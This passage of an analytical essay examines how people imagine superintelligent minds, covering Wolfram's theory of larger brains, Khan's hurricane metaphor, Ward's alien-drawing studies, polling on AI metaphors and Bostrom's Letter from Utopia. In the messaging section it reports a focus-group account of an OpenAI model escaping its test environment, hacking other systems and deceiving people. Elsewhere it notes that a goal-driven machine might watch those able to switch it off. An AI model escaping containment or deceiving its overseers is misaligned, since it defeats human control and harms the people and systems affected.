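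A larger brain would still be limited by irreducibility. Suppose Rule 30 has no shortcut and the work grows with the square of the number of rows. A machine with a thousand times our computing power would then get only about 32 times as far down the middle column in the same time. Wolfram also suspects that some notations are too hard for any brain-like system to understand, whatever its size. His example is combinators, which can express any computation with a few abstract symbols but which most people find almost impossible to follow.

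Wolfram calls a system "brain-like" if it takes in a great deal of sensory data and reduces it to a single stream of decisions. More neurons wouldn't change that. A mind with several streams of thought that branched and merged would need a different architecture. Different senses could matter as much as size. A mind that relied on smell would describe the world by drifting odours instead of shapes, and might have little use for the idea of an object. In a March 2026 question-and-answer session, Wolfram said that new senses would almost certainly open up new branches of science, as the telescope and microscope did.

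### Whether it could explain itself to us

Wolfram expects translation between two brains of similar size to work about as well as it does between human languages if they live in similar surroundings, even if they divide up the world differently. A much larger brain would use concepts for which we have no words. He thinks it could still give us a rough version of its thoughts, as we might for a five-year-old, but we would miss most of what it was thinking. He compares this to a dog listening to people discuss philosophy and catching an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

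Wolfram had already argued, in *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), that a perfect translator must exist in principle, because sophisticated computations can imitate one another. But it would probably require an irreducible amount of work, more than a mind like ours could manage. We could expect to translate only those features where some regularity makes the job easier.

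We can't tell from the number of extra words how much of a larger brain's language we would fail to understand. Our 30,000 words can form 27 trillion three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but a language with a million words might still contain only abbreviations for short phrases of ours, and then we could understand all of it, slowly. A word would be much harder to understand if it stood for a regularity that no phrase of manageable length could describe. Wolfram doesn't estimate how many of a larger brain's concepts would be like that.

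In some of his examples, the gap seems to be one of education. Craftsmen laid nested patterns in mosaics in the early 1200s, yet apparently nobody discussed such patterns systematically until the late twentieth century, when mathematicians had the idea of fractals. Universal computation also came late, and is now easy to explain. People didn't need larger brains to understand either idea. But no amount of schooling would let the dog follow the philosophers. Wolfram suspects that we could learn some of the missing concepts if someone showed us where to look, and that others would take more brain than we have.

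### Small networks and damaged ones

Wolfram has no brain with 100 trillion neurons to study, so he relies on artificial neural networks. These seem to have passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew, which he calls suggestive, although developers usually gave the larger ones more training data as well. Inside the networks he sees clusters of activity that might count as concepts. A single network could easily contain millions, most with no name in any human language. He adds that these clusters may be incidental and of no use anywhere else.

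In 2023 Wolfram used an image generator to make pictures of concepts we have no names for. He asked it for a cat in a party hat, then moved away from that request through a space with 2,304 dimensions. Near the starting point the pictures still showed cats, some of them demonic. Further out they showed things that looked as if they should be recognisable, but he couldn't name them. He calls this region "interconcept space" and estimates that recognisable cats take up about 10^-600 of the whole space.

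That number is so small largely because the space has so many dimensions, though it sounds as if our concepts cover almost nothing. Halving the width of a square leaves a quarter of its area, and halving the width of a cube leaves an eighth of its volume. In 2,304 dimensions, an island 55% as wide as the space would fill about 10^-600 of it.

Wolfram then made the network "alien" by setting parts of it to zero. The cat's expression changed, its paws came out wrong, or the picture dissolved into noise. He compares this to the effects of a stroke, but that comparison weakens his case, because an injured brain isn't a mind with other concepts. The network was also trained entirely on pictures that humans put on the web.

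Wolfram describes a different experiment on irreducibility itself in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024). He trained a network on 32 million examples of a simple program similar to Rule 30, to see whether it could predict the second half of a pattern from the first. It succeeded where the behaviour was simple and was only vaguely right elsewhere. A network that had to predict the paths of three bodies attracting one another had similar results. Wolfram takes that network's failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

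This is weak evidence. If the networks had succeeded, they would have shown that shortcuts exist, but they could have failed even if shortcuts do exist. The first network had about 800,000 parameters, and even Hla's small model of pre-1900 text has four thousand times as many. These experiments are best read as illustrations of what a regularity without a name might look like, since they can't show what a larger mind would find.

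### Elephants, whales and vocabulary

Elephants are a problem for Wolfram, as they are for anyone who ranks minds by their neurons. When the California Institute for Machine Consciousness announced a discussion between Wolfram and the AI researcher Joscha Bach, it asked why elephants aren't smarter than humans. In *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2025), the podcast Into the Impossible asked why whales aren't building rockets.

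Wolfram's answer is that brain size matters relative to the amount of sensory input, which depends roughly on the body's surface area. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but if the two were the same shape, a five-tonne elephant would have about 18 times as much skin. It would therefore have about a sixth as many neurons for each unit of skin. This ranks elephants below people, as expected, but taken literally, the measure also implies that closing your eyes increases your effective brain size, because it reduces sensory input. The measure is also hard to apply to an AI, which has no skin and can receive as much or as little data as its makers choose.

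The number of concepts isn't a good measure of thought either. Someone who memorises the names of 30,000 beetles has doubled her vocabulary without understanding much more. Wolfram himself says that abstraction keeps the number down, because one statement about big cats can replace separate ones about lions and tigers. Newton's laws replaced separate accounts of falling apples and orbiting planets. A larger brain might understand more than we do with fewer concepts, and Wolfram admits that he knows no way to tell how many concepts would be useful.

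The essay has drawn few published replies, and they are mostly informal. On Hacker News, a commenter called necovek disputed the idea of a single stream of decisions, arguing that a beginner at tennis has to concentrate on position, posture and grip, while a practised player manages them all in parallel. Wolfram allows for something like this when he says that training can organise part of the brain's unconscious activity. But the more a brain can do in parallel, the less clear it is that several streams of thought would need a new architecture.

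### How much depends on the ruliad

Wolfram ends by placing every mind in what he calls the ruliad, the combined result of all possible computations, which he believes underlies physics and mathematics. In his account, a larger mind occupies a larger region of it. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he even counts the weather as an alien intelligence, because he considers its computations as sophisticated as ours.

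This wider theory is contentious. *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020), a critical blog post, argues that his research is far from being testable against real data. His central argument about brains doesn't require physics to come from the ruliad. It is only that finite minds rely on regularities, that a larger mind might use more of them, and that no mind has a shortcut for everything. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) also proposes, for mathematics, that concepts are patterns in computation. But his claim that larger brains of our kind would find the same core laws of physics does depend on the wider theory. Without the ruliad, the "region" that a mind occupies is a picture like Yudkowsky's map, and nobody can measure it.

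The weather also shows why sophisticated computation is a poor guide to the capability gap. A storm may compute as much as a brain does, but it can't plan. And we can't tell from a thousandfold increase in neurons how much more a mind could do.

Wolfram is much better at explaining how a mind could differ from ours in kind. He gives readers something definite to imagine, a mind that notices regularities we overlook and has words for them. He also separates what more neurons might add from what would require new senses or a different architecture.

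Wolfram offers one idea about what experience feels like, which is that conscious experience comes from the limitation that squeezes all the brain's activity into a single thread. A larger brain of the same design would still have one thread, and a mind that covered the whole ruliad would have none, because nothing would distinguish it as an individual. This idea covers how many streams of experience there would be, but not what they would be like. *Wolfram’s Ruliad Needs an Observer It Cannot Contain* (Shelton, 2026) makes a related objection to the ruliad as a whole, that it may contain every possible rule but still needs someone to see it.

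Wolfram hardly discusses how a larger mind would relate to us. He does ask where it would "want to go", and answers that there are infinitely many directions and that ours was largely a coincidence of history.

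## Hurricanes, aliens and tools: the images people form and what they do to opinion

Wolfram counts the weather as an alien intelligence. Nora Khan, a critic of art and technology, also uses weather in *Towards a Poetics Of Artificial Superintelligence* (2015, revised 2020), but she compares a superintelligence to a storm to change what readers picture. She complains that people imagine a superintelligence as a robot pet, a cyborg who turns out to be human underneath, or a very clever person with no feelings.

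### Khan's case against human-shaped images

Khan finds these images boring and potentially disastrous. On the danger, she follows Bostrom, who warned in his 2014 book that anthropomorphism gives people unfounded expectations about how quickly an AI would improve, what it could do and what would motivate it. Someone who pictures an AI as a clever, unemotional person may prepare for an opponent they could flatter, bore or outvote.

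She also suggests that better metaphors could reduce the risk, because people with a fitting image of the danger would be better equipped to face it. She gives no evidence for this, and she admits that better poetic language probably won't save us if a machine is going to crush us. Her other reason for wanting new images, which is easier to accept, is that many discussions of future AI avoid the question of how it would feel to live alongside something so powerful, and technical descriptions don't answer it.

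Khan offers a glossary of nine images and invites readers to add their own. She hopes that none is anthropomorphic, but architects, sovereigns and the members of a search party are all people. In the entry on the sovereign, a machine rations water during a drought and gives the water to the plants and animals that supply its fuel, while people go thirsty. Khan calls this decision amoral rather than immoral. A human king could make the same decision for the same reason, so the example shows how the machine might treat us but nothing unfamiliar about its mind.

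### The hurricane and the star system

Two of the entries come from a remark Bostrom made in 2013, when he advised the essayist Ross Andersen to picture an AI as something in nature that is powerful but indifferent to us, such as a hurricane or a star system. Khan writes that this image made a deeper impression on her than any technical description had. In her version, sirens sound before anyone sees the hurricane. The eye is up to forty miles wide and completely calm, and the winds around it blow at 150 to 200 miles an hour. People can chart the storm and prepare for it, but they can't control it.

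The hurricane analogy helps people imagine harm without malice. People who imagine a resentful robot tend to ask why a machine would hate us, but a hurricane doesn't prompt that question. The analogy also conveys that there may be nobody to bargain with, and that a force can destroy a town without being aware of the people in it.

However, a hurricane doesn't respond to what people do. It can't look for a way round a sea wall, and it weakens over land because it loses the warm water that feeds it. Forecasters can plot its path days ahead partly because it doesn't change course in response to their forecasts. In the passage that Khan quotes, Andersen goes on to describe an AI that, unlike a hurricane, models chess moves, predicts how well each would work and chooses accordingly.

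Khan tries to make the hurricane more like a superintelligence by giving it a goal, which is to get rid of trapped heat and reach a thermal balance whatever the consequences. But a hurricane only moves heat as physics dictates, and if that counts as pursuing a goal, so does a cup of tea going cold. A superintelligence could choose among different ways to reach its goal, and switch to another if we blocked the first.

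The word "indifferent" also means something different in each case. A hurricane is indifferent to everything, whereas a machine with a goal would be indifferent only to things that didn't affect that goal. People who can switch the machine off do affect its goal, so it might study them closely.

The hurricane comparison also has a political problem. It suggests that people can only prepare for AI, when in fact companies choose to build it and governments can stop them or set conditions. In a note to the 2020 version, Khan writes that she had left no room in the original for the politics of such speculation, and that her position has since changed. The hurricane is a good example of what she means, because it leaves out the decision to build AI, which is the stage at which people have the most control.

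Khan's star system has two dwarf stars orbiting a pulsar, a dense star that spins rapidly and sends out beams of radiation. The system is remote, immensely powerful and held together by invisible forces. It conveys lasting influence better than the hurricane does, because a hurricane passes, while a star can hold a planet in orbit for billions of years. People might likewise find their lives arranged around a machine that took no particular interest in them.

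But star systems of this kind are among the most predictable things in nature. Astronomers have timed the pulses from one precisely enough to test general relativity. We might be able to predict that a superintelligence would reach its goal but not how, just as we can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will play. The distance is also misleading, since the machine would presumably be in somebody's data centre.

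Both images avoid suggesting a humanlike mind by comparing superintelligence to things that have no mind. They make it easy to believe that a superintelligence could destroy a city, but they don't suggest that it could lie.

### Two legs, two eyes and a mouth

Khan takes her complaint about human-shaped images partly from the poet Jackie Wang, who was disappointed by the aliens at the UFO museum in Roswell. Wang wrote that they could have looked like anything, but they had two legs, two eyes and a mouth. They looked like humans with bigger heads, slimmer bodies and one finger fewer on each hand. The alien Wang imagines changes shape and is both impossibly large and as small as a full stop. It communicates through smells, telepathic song and weeping, has the consciousness of a fungus, and dies every night.

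In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) recounts plenty of history that supports Wang's complaint. In 1835 a newspaper hoax convinced readers that furry people with bat wings lived on the Moon. In the early twentieth century the inventors Tesla, Edison and Marconi all thought they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code.

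Hoaxers and museums have reasons to prefer aliens that visitors will recognise, so these examples don't show that people can't imagine stranger ones. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward tested whether they can by asking people to invent, draw and describe an animal from another planet. Most of the creatures had sense organs, limbs, and matching left and right halves, according to *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, which used a similar drawing task with Russians and Emiratis. The researchers scored each drawing on symmetry, two eyes and four limbs, which are features of most people's creatures. Ward found the same resemblance to Earth animals in the work of professional science fiction writers, and telling people to use their wildest imagination didn't get rid of it.

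Ward and his colleagues later looked at where the creatures came from. They asked 30 students to write down the first 20 animals that came to mind, and 28 of them included a cat. Another 71 students imagined a planet very different from Earth, drew an animal that lived there, and then wrote about what had influenced them. Forty-five named at least one particular Earth animal as an influence. They named 32 animals in total, 29 of which were on the first group's lists. Animals that more students in the first group had listed tended to influence more of the drawings. Only about a fifth of the students' statements mentioned other influences such as science fiction.

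Ward's explanation is that people take the easiest route by altering a familiar example, much as the makers of the Roswell aliens seem to have done with a human being. In another experiment, his group asked students to imagine extraterrestrials that were intelligent, were emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs. The students gave these creatures a more human form than when the researchers specified no attributes. This is the result that matters most for superintelligence, because asking readers to imagine a very intelligent being pushes them towards imagining a human one.

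The students' drawings may be reasonable biology, since eyes have evolved many times on Earth and an alien might have them too. Djorgovski notes that similar forms can arise by very different evolutionary paths, although he adds that those animals all shared the same planet. This argument from evolution doesn't apply to an AI, which never had to find food or avoid being eaten.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) gave 100 people a written version of the task, asking each to imagine a creature on an alien planet and describe it in detail. Three language models then counted how many of ten features, including movement, senses, feeding and reproduction, departed from those of a typical Earth animal. A feature counted only if it differed in kind, so rolling scored a point for movement but having six legs did not. People averaged 1.93 departures out of 10, while the averages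 for ten language models given the same instruction ranged from 2.16 to 6.88.

The human score is probably a little unfair because the judges assumed a creature reproduced like an Earth animal if its description didn't say how it reproduced, so longer descriptions tended to score higher. Across six versions of the instruction, Ministral 3 14B, a fairly small model, scored best and GPT-6 Luna scored worst, so a model's score doesn't indicate how capable it is.

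Only one of the ten features concerns the mind, and it covers where thinking happens, such as in a central nervous system or across a hive. A creature could roll about in an ammonia ocean, feed on radiation and still think like a human. Wang's alien would do well on the test, but Wang also gives it the human feelings of yearning, empathy and a sense of failure.

Ward's work suggests a better approach. People who started from an abstract description of the task, rather than a particular animal, produced creatures that judges rated as more original. Someone using this approach to imagine a mind would start by asking what it can detect, what it remembers and what it is trying to bring about. Khan's glossary instead replaces one familiar thing with another, which is easier.

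### Fiction about minds that nobody can portray

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that writers often regard conveying a truly alien mind as one of the hardest tasks in the genre. Stanisław Lem made this difficulty the subject of his novel *Solaris* (1961). An ocean covers the planet Solaris and somehow corrects its orbit around two suns. The ocean also forms enormous structures, which scientists have catalogued for generations without learning what they are for.

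When the crew of a research station direct X-rays at the ocean, human visitors begin to appear on board, apparently formed from the crew's own memories. The visitor who comes to the psychologist Kris Kelvin is his dead wife. The crew never find out whether the ocean intends the visitors as a gift, a punishment or an experiment, or whether it intends anything. (Djorgovski describes it as an intelligence in a formative stage, but in the novel this is a guess that Kelvin discusses with a colleague near the end.)

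Lem's ocean is a better image than the hurricane in one respect, because it reacts to what people do. Lem shows how different it is from us almost entirely through the scientists' failure to explain those reactions. But any author can make a mind incomprehensible by withholding the explanation, and the reader then can't tell whether the behaviour has profound thoughts behind it or none. Lem's scientists disagree about this too.

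Vernor Vinge ran into the problem as a young writer. In the 1960s he published *Bookworm, Run!*, a story in which researchers use a computer to raise a chimpanzee's intelligence. He later recalled that he never wrote the important story, a sequel about the first human to receive the same treatment. He did once try something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, opening his letter by telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

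Vinge could write about the chimpanzee because its new thoughts were within his own range, but the enhanced human would need thoughts that were beyond him. Campbell was right that no author could write those thoughts, since any insight an author writes down is one the author has had. But he was too pessimistic about stories in general. An author can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, which is how Yudkowsky could write about fast minds. An author can also describe what a superior mind brings about and leave out the reasoning. But an author still can't put a superhuman idea on the page and have the reader recognise how good it is.

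### The images people already have

Khan and Lem choose their images with care, but most people get theirs elsewhere. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp collected metaphors for AI from the American public between May 2023 and August 2024. They recruited about a thousand people a month for twelve of those months. They asked each person for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ... because ...", without suggesting any images. After removing unusable answers, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 groups with the help of clustering software. The table gives fourteen of the groups.

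| Image | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | No clear trend |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | No clear trend |
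| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

The question was about AI as people knew it at the time, mostly chatbots, so the answers don't show how people picture a superintelligence. But a writer on superintelligence has to replace the ideas about AI that readers already have. A reader who thinks of AI as a calculator or a better search engine will find it odd to hear that AI might have goals of its own.

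None of the 20 groups matches Khan's hurricane. The closest is probably the unexplored realm, which includes oceans, jungles and outer space. People who chose it generally wrote about discovery and wonder rather than fear. So comparing AI to something vast in nature needn't make it seem threatening. The effect depends largely on what readers already associate with the image.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each comparison made AI sound. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while one for competence fell by 8%. People were increasingly comparing AI to friends and assistants, the opposite of the shift Khan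 had hoped for.

The warmth score is a rough instrument. It depends on how close the wording of a metaphor is to lists of warm and cold words. One person wrote that AI is like a dog, which can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite, and this counted as warm. (Barnett objected that writers pick whichever animal suits their case, but this person fitted both cases into one dog.)

People whose metaphors scored higher for warmth and competence tended to trust AI more. Those who compared it to a brain or a god also tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The result for gods may surprise writers who use godlike power as a warning, but many of the people who chose this image meant that AI knows everything, which is a reason to ask it for advice.

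The links were modest. Age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and how much people used AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors accounted for another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism accounted for 6% more. The survey also can't show that the images cause the trust, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has found a chatbot helpful may start calling it a friend, or someone who thinks of it as a friend may start to rely on it.

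### What messages do to people's concern

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys, because the researchers decide who reads what. In one experiment, an honours student and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot, a deepfake or biased facial recognition. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The researchers measured people's concern about AI before and after they read the story.

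Every story raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, even though it was the only one set in the future rather than drawn from the news.

This supports the general advice to be concrete, but it is awkward for writers on superintelligence because the stories made the victim vivid rather than the AI. A reader can picture in detail a person dying of a nerve agent and learn nothing about the AI that designed it.

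*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and those about catastrophe did badly. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The paper names no funder. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked which message in each set would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition.

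Messages about jobs ranked first, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, ranked last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it ranked low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and didn't test whether they apply to AI.

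The researchers conclude that existential risk isn't an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't establish this. It only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. They also didn't check whether anyone went on to sign anything.

Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also matters a good deal. One line about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. Small personal stories like this worked in the experiment on victims, but this one was among the least persuasive messages, perhaps because a single sentence is too short for readers to care about the person in it.

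Political scientists at the University of Zurich also found that people were much more worried about AI's present risks than about future catastrophes. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about AI's benefits.

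A real event may make future risks easier to believe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that Engagious, an American research firm, held in July and August. Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

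For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

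It is hard to say how much of this came from the incident, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which few users believed of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The summary also gives no scores or number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was, and it doesn't name the client. Still, the result is plausible, because listeners have to trust a company head's prediction to accept the warnings, whereas the incident had already happened.

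The incident also told participants something about the machine, which the stories about victims didn't. They learned that an AI system could get out of a place where people had put it and mislead them. But the second round prompted them to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so some had apparently fitted the new facts into a character they already knew. (The script had itself acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood.)

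### Concern is not understanding

All of these tests measured how worried people were, what they believed about the risks, or which messages they thought would move them to act, but none measured whether anyone had come to understand a mind unlike their own. An image as frightening as a lion's den, which the LessWrong author wanted, could easily make people more worried without helping them understand such a mind.

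Ward's experiments come closer because they measured how far people could depart from familiar examples, though mostly when imagining bodies. None of the researchers discussed above tested people's understanding of an unfamiliar mind, but others may have.

Such a test seems possible. Researchers could give one group the hurricane analogy, another the gorilla analogy and a third a plain description, then tell everyone about an imaginary machine with a stated goal and abilities. They could ask whether the machine would take revenge for an insult, hide a plan from its makers, or stop once it had won. People who understood what they were told about the machine would give answers that followed from it, while the others would presumably answer as if the machine were a person or a storm. A good score would show only that someone could reason from the information given, since there is no superintelligence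 to check the answers against.

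## Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia": appealing to the reader's best memory

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* is a short piece of fiction in which a posthuman from one of the reader's possible futures writes to ask for help in coming into existence. Like the students who drew aliens mostly by altering animals they knew, it begins with something familiar, the happiest moment the reader can remember. It is mainly about what it would be like to be such a mind, which the comparisons with gorillas and hurricanes leave out.

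### How the letter works

Bostrom has rewritten *Letter from Utopia* several times. An early version (2005) differs a good deal from the current one (2008, last revised in 2020), but both follow the same steps.

The posthuman first claims to be the reader's close relation, a person the reader may one day become. Others in Utopia are possible futures of children not yet born, or artificial persons humans might create. All of them depend on people alive today to make them real.

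The posthuman then admits that words will fail, and feels as badly equipped as someone attacking an elephant with a pen. In the early version, the posthuman starts to describe the surroundings but breaks off with "But never mind what my eyes see!"

The posthuman then asks whether you have ever known a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, creative work, a success with friends or a melody. You may have felt that you had been asleep until then, and wondered why life couldn't always be like this. Within hours, the "soot" of ordinary life had covered the feeling. This forgetting supports Bostrom's case. If someone on a commuter train can't even recall how the best evening of her life felt, her failure to imagine anything better is poor evidence that nothing better is possible.

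After you recall the memory, the posthuman tells you that life in Utopia doesn't resemble it. "I'm pointing to it as a landmark only," the posthuman writes in the early version. "It shows a direction." To move in that direction, humans must extend their healthy lives, expand their minds and raise their well-being. The posthuman promises that the change can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult, but gives no timetable and warns that many have been destroyed in pursuit of a brighter future.

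Bostrom's line about music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to Muzak has a similar structure. The letter is more personal because readers extrapolate from the difference between two of their own states. They have experienced both states, but they know anything beyond the better one only by description.

### Eight kilometres and a million light years

In the early version, if eight kilometres separate your plateau from the tallest peak you know, you would have to continue for another million light years to reach the posthuman. A light year is about 9.46 trillion kilometres, so the second distance is about 1.2 × 10^18 times the first.

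Happiness has no agreed unit, so the number means little until we say what choices it would justify. One way is to trade intensity for time. If one second of an experience is worth a thousand seconds of another that is a thousandth as good, then a second in Utopia is worth 37 billion years at your peak, nearly three times the age of the universe.

Gambles offer another way to compare values. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future could be, counts one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than the second for certain. We can apply the same kind of test to the letter. Suppose you can have either an hour at your peak or a gamble on sixty coin tosses, which gives you an hour in Utopia if they all land heads and an ordinary hour otherwise. The chance of sixty heads is about one in 1.15 × 10^18,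 so by the letter's figures you should slightly prefer the gamble. Hardly anyone would. The people who refuse it may be making a mistake, or perhaps nothing could be worth a million trillion times as much to them as their best hour.

People's reports of their own experiences imply much smaller ratios. Forethought mentions a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If each new record were twice as intense as the last, someone would need to break their record sixty times to roughly match the posthuman. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. If he meant five seconds, the ratio is about 60 million to one. Forethought thinks he was probably exaggerating, but even his ratio is about 20 billion times smaller than the letter's.

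The number therefore conveys little more than "unimaginably far". A thousand light years would probably have had the same effect on most readers.

Extrapolating from your best memory also assumes that experience can keep getting better, but the difference between that memory and ordinary life doesn't show how much better it can get. In his essay on becoming posthuman, Bostrom accepts that humans may have an upper limit, beyond which lasting happiness would turn into mania or some other imbalance. He suggests that differently built minds might not share this limit, and that an experience that would consume us might be merely "spicy" to them. He doesn't commit himself on whether such levels of pleasure are possible, whereas the posthuman in the letter has no doubt that they are.

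Bostrom has removed the distance from the current version, where the posthuman writes that your best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is to the actual sun. He also changed a smaller phrase. In a 2010 version, which the blog Qualia Computing reprints in *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, the posthuman has something "not merely more" of what humans have. In the current version, it is "not more of what you have".

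The ink suggests that life in Utopia differs from ours in kind, rather than in amount as the distance suggested, since no quantity of yellow ink would give off sunlight. Although the ink is probably a better picture of an unfamiliar mind, it weakens the appeal to memory. The posthuman still insists that your memory shows you which way to go, but it is hard to see how it could if life in Utopia isn't more of anything you have felt.

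### Ways of living outside the human range

Bostrom argues for the letter's main idea in the essay on becoming posthuman, which opens with Berkeley's remark about being an angel for an hour. Someone who had been an angel could compare that life with a human one, and Bostrom looks for real people who can make a similar comparison. He thinks musically gifted people are at least as eager to become more musical as people with little talent are. Most healthy 90-year-olds want another year of life. If the people who know a capacity best still want more of it, it would be odd for further gains to lose their value exactly where the human range ends.

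Young children can't understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. Bostrom suggests that we may all be like children about emotions that our brains can't yet produce.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) drew a figure called "The Space of Possible Modes of Being", labelled "not drawn to scale", with regions accessible to animals, humans, transhumans and posthumans. A mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life, so the figure covers ways of living and feeling, whereas Yudkowsky's map covers possible minds. Bostrom thinks we may lack the brainpower to understand posthuman concerns, much as we can describe a sphere in 200 dimensions but can't visualise it. He doesn't claim that posthumans would have thoughts that no human sentence could express.

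Bostrom also argues from the size of the range of possible ways to live. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests, lakes and the sea stretching to the horizon. Even before exploring this land, the tribe has reason to expect valuable things there. Similarly, if the range of posthuman lives is vastly larger than the human range, it would be surprising if the human range contained all the best ways to live.

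This is a reasonable argument that some better lives are possible, though Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible. The size of the space of possible lives also doesn't show how much better the best ones would be. The tallest of a billion people is not twice as tall as the tallest of a thousand, but the richest of a billion may be many thousands of times richer than the richest of a thousand. Forethought thinks the value of experiences varies more like wealth than like height. The survey and Dostoevsky's remark offer a little support for this.

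### Whose approval counts

Even if posthumans loved their lives, we might ask why their opinion should matter to us. Bostrom's answer draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A posthuman pleasure could therefore already be one of your values, even though you don't want it yet, so exploring posthuman lives wouldn't require you to give up your present values.

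Becoming acquainted with something may change the person who judges it, a problem the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses in her work on transformative experience. If a drug made people delight in counting grains of sand, someone who took it would sincerely approve of her choice afterwards, but her approval would show only that the drug had worked.

Bostrom illustrates a related problem by comparing a man called Joe Bloggs with the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, even by Bloggs's standards, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could avoid this if the change added capacities without removing old ones, came slowly, and left the person with her memories, many of her desires and her relationships. She would also choose each step freely and could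 still use her old capacities from time to time.

That last condition helps with the sand drug, because someone who can still enjoy her old pleasures can compare them with the new one. But it doesn't solve the problem completely, because the drug might leave the old pleasures as they were and make counting sand seem better.

To the objection that even gradual change replaces one person with another, Bostrom replies that by such a strict standard growing up does too, and nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. This is a good reply about identity, but the comparison with children is weaker as evidence that posthuman life would be good. A child who doubts that love is worth the fuss can ask an adult, and billions of people have grown up. In the letter, the posthuman and other inhabitants of Utopia "bear witness" to how good their lives are, but their testimony was written by Bostrom,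 who has not lived a posthuman life.

### Concrete and sublime utopias

Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote the report on power-seeking AI, admires the letter and defends its lack of detail. He distinguishes concrete utopias, which have familiar, human-sized features, from sublime ones, where the emphasis is on how far they lie beyond our understanding. One of his friends imagines a very concrete utopia in which he sits on a giant pile of pizza and plays video games all day.

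Carlsmith complains that concrete utopias are too small. Their inventors usually take people as they are, remove their problems and add more of what they already enjoy. He likes Bostrom's example of great apes who, deciding whether to evolve into humans, list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans can have all the bananas they want, but the apes would have missed almost everything that makes human life different from theirs. A concrete utopia is likely to similarly understate how different life could be from ours, especially if it leaves people's capacities unchanged.

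A sublime utopia can fail because readers find it hard to care about something they can't understand at all. People who dislike hymns may object to a heaven full of hymn-singing. A perfect union with God gives them less to object to, but also less to look forward to. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom avoids this problem by starting from the reader's own best moments. Carlsmith prefers the 2008 version of the letter to the current one.

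Carlsmith thinks those moments come close to proving that life can be at least that good, but they can't prove that anything better is possible. To support that further claim, he points out that the brain is small and slow compared with what physics allows. This makes more intense experiences plausible but doesn't show that they would be better. He admits that he could be wrong about how much is at stake. If he is, his best guess is that he is wrong about our values, which might not extend to anything much deeper or more intense than what we have now. Someone who turned down the sixty coin tosses might have such values.

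### Two replies

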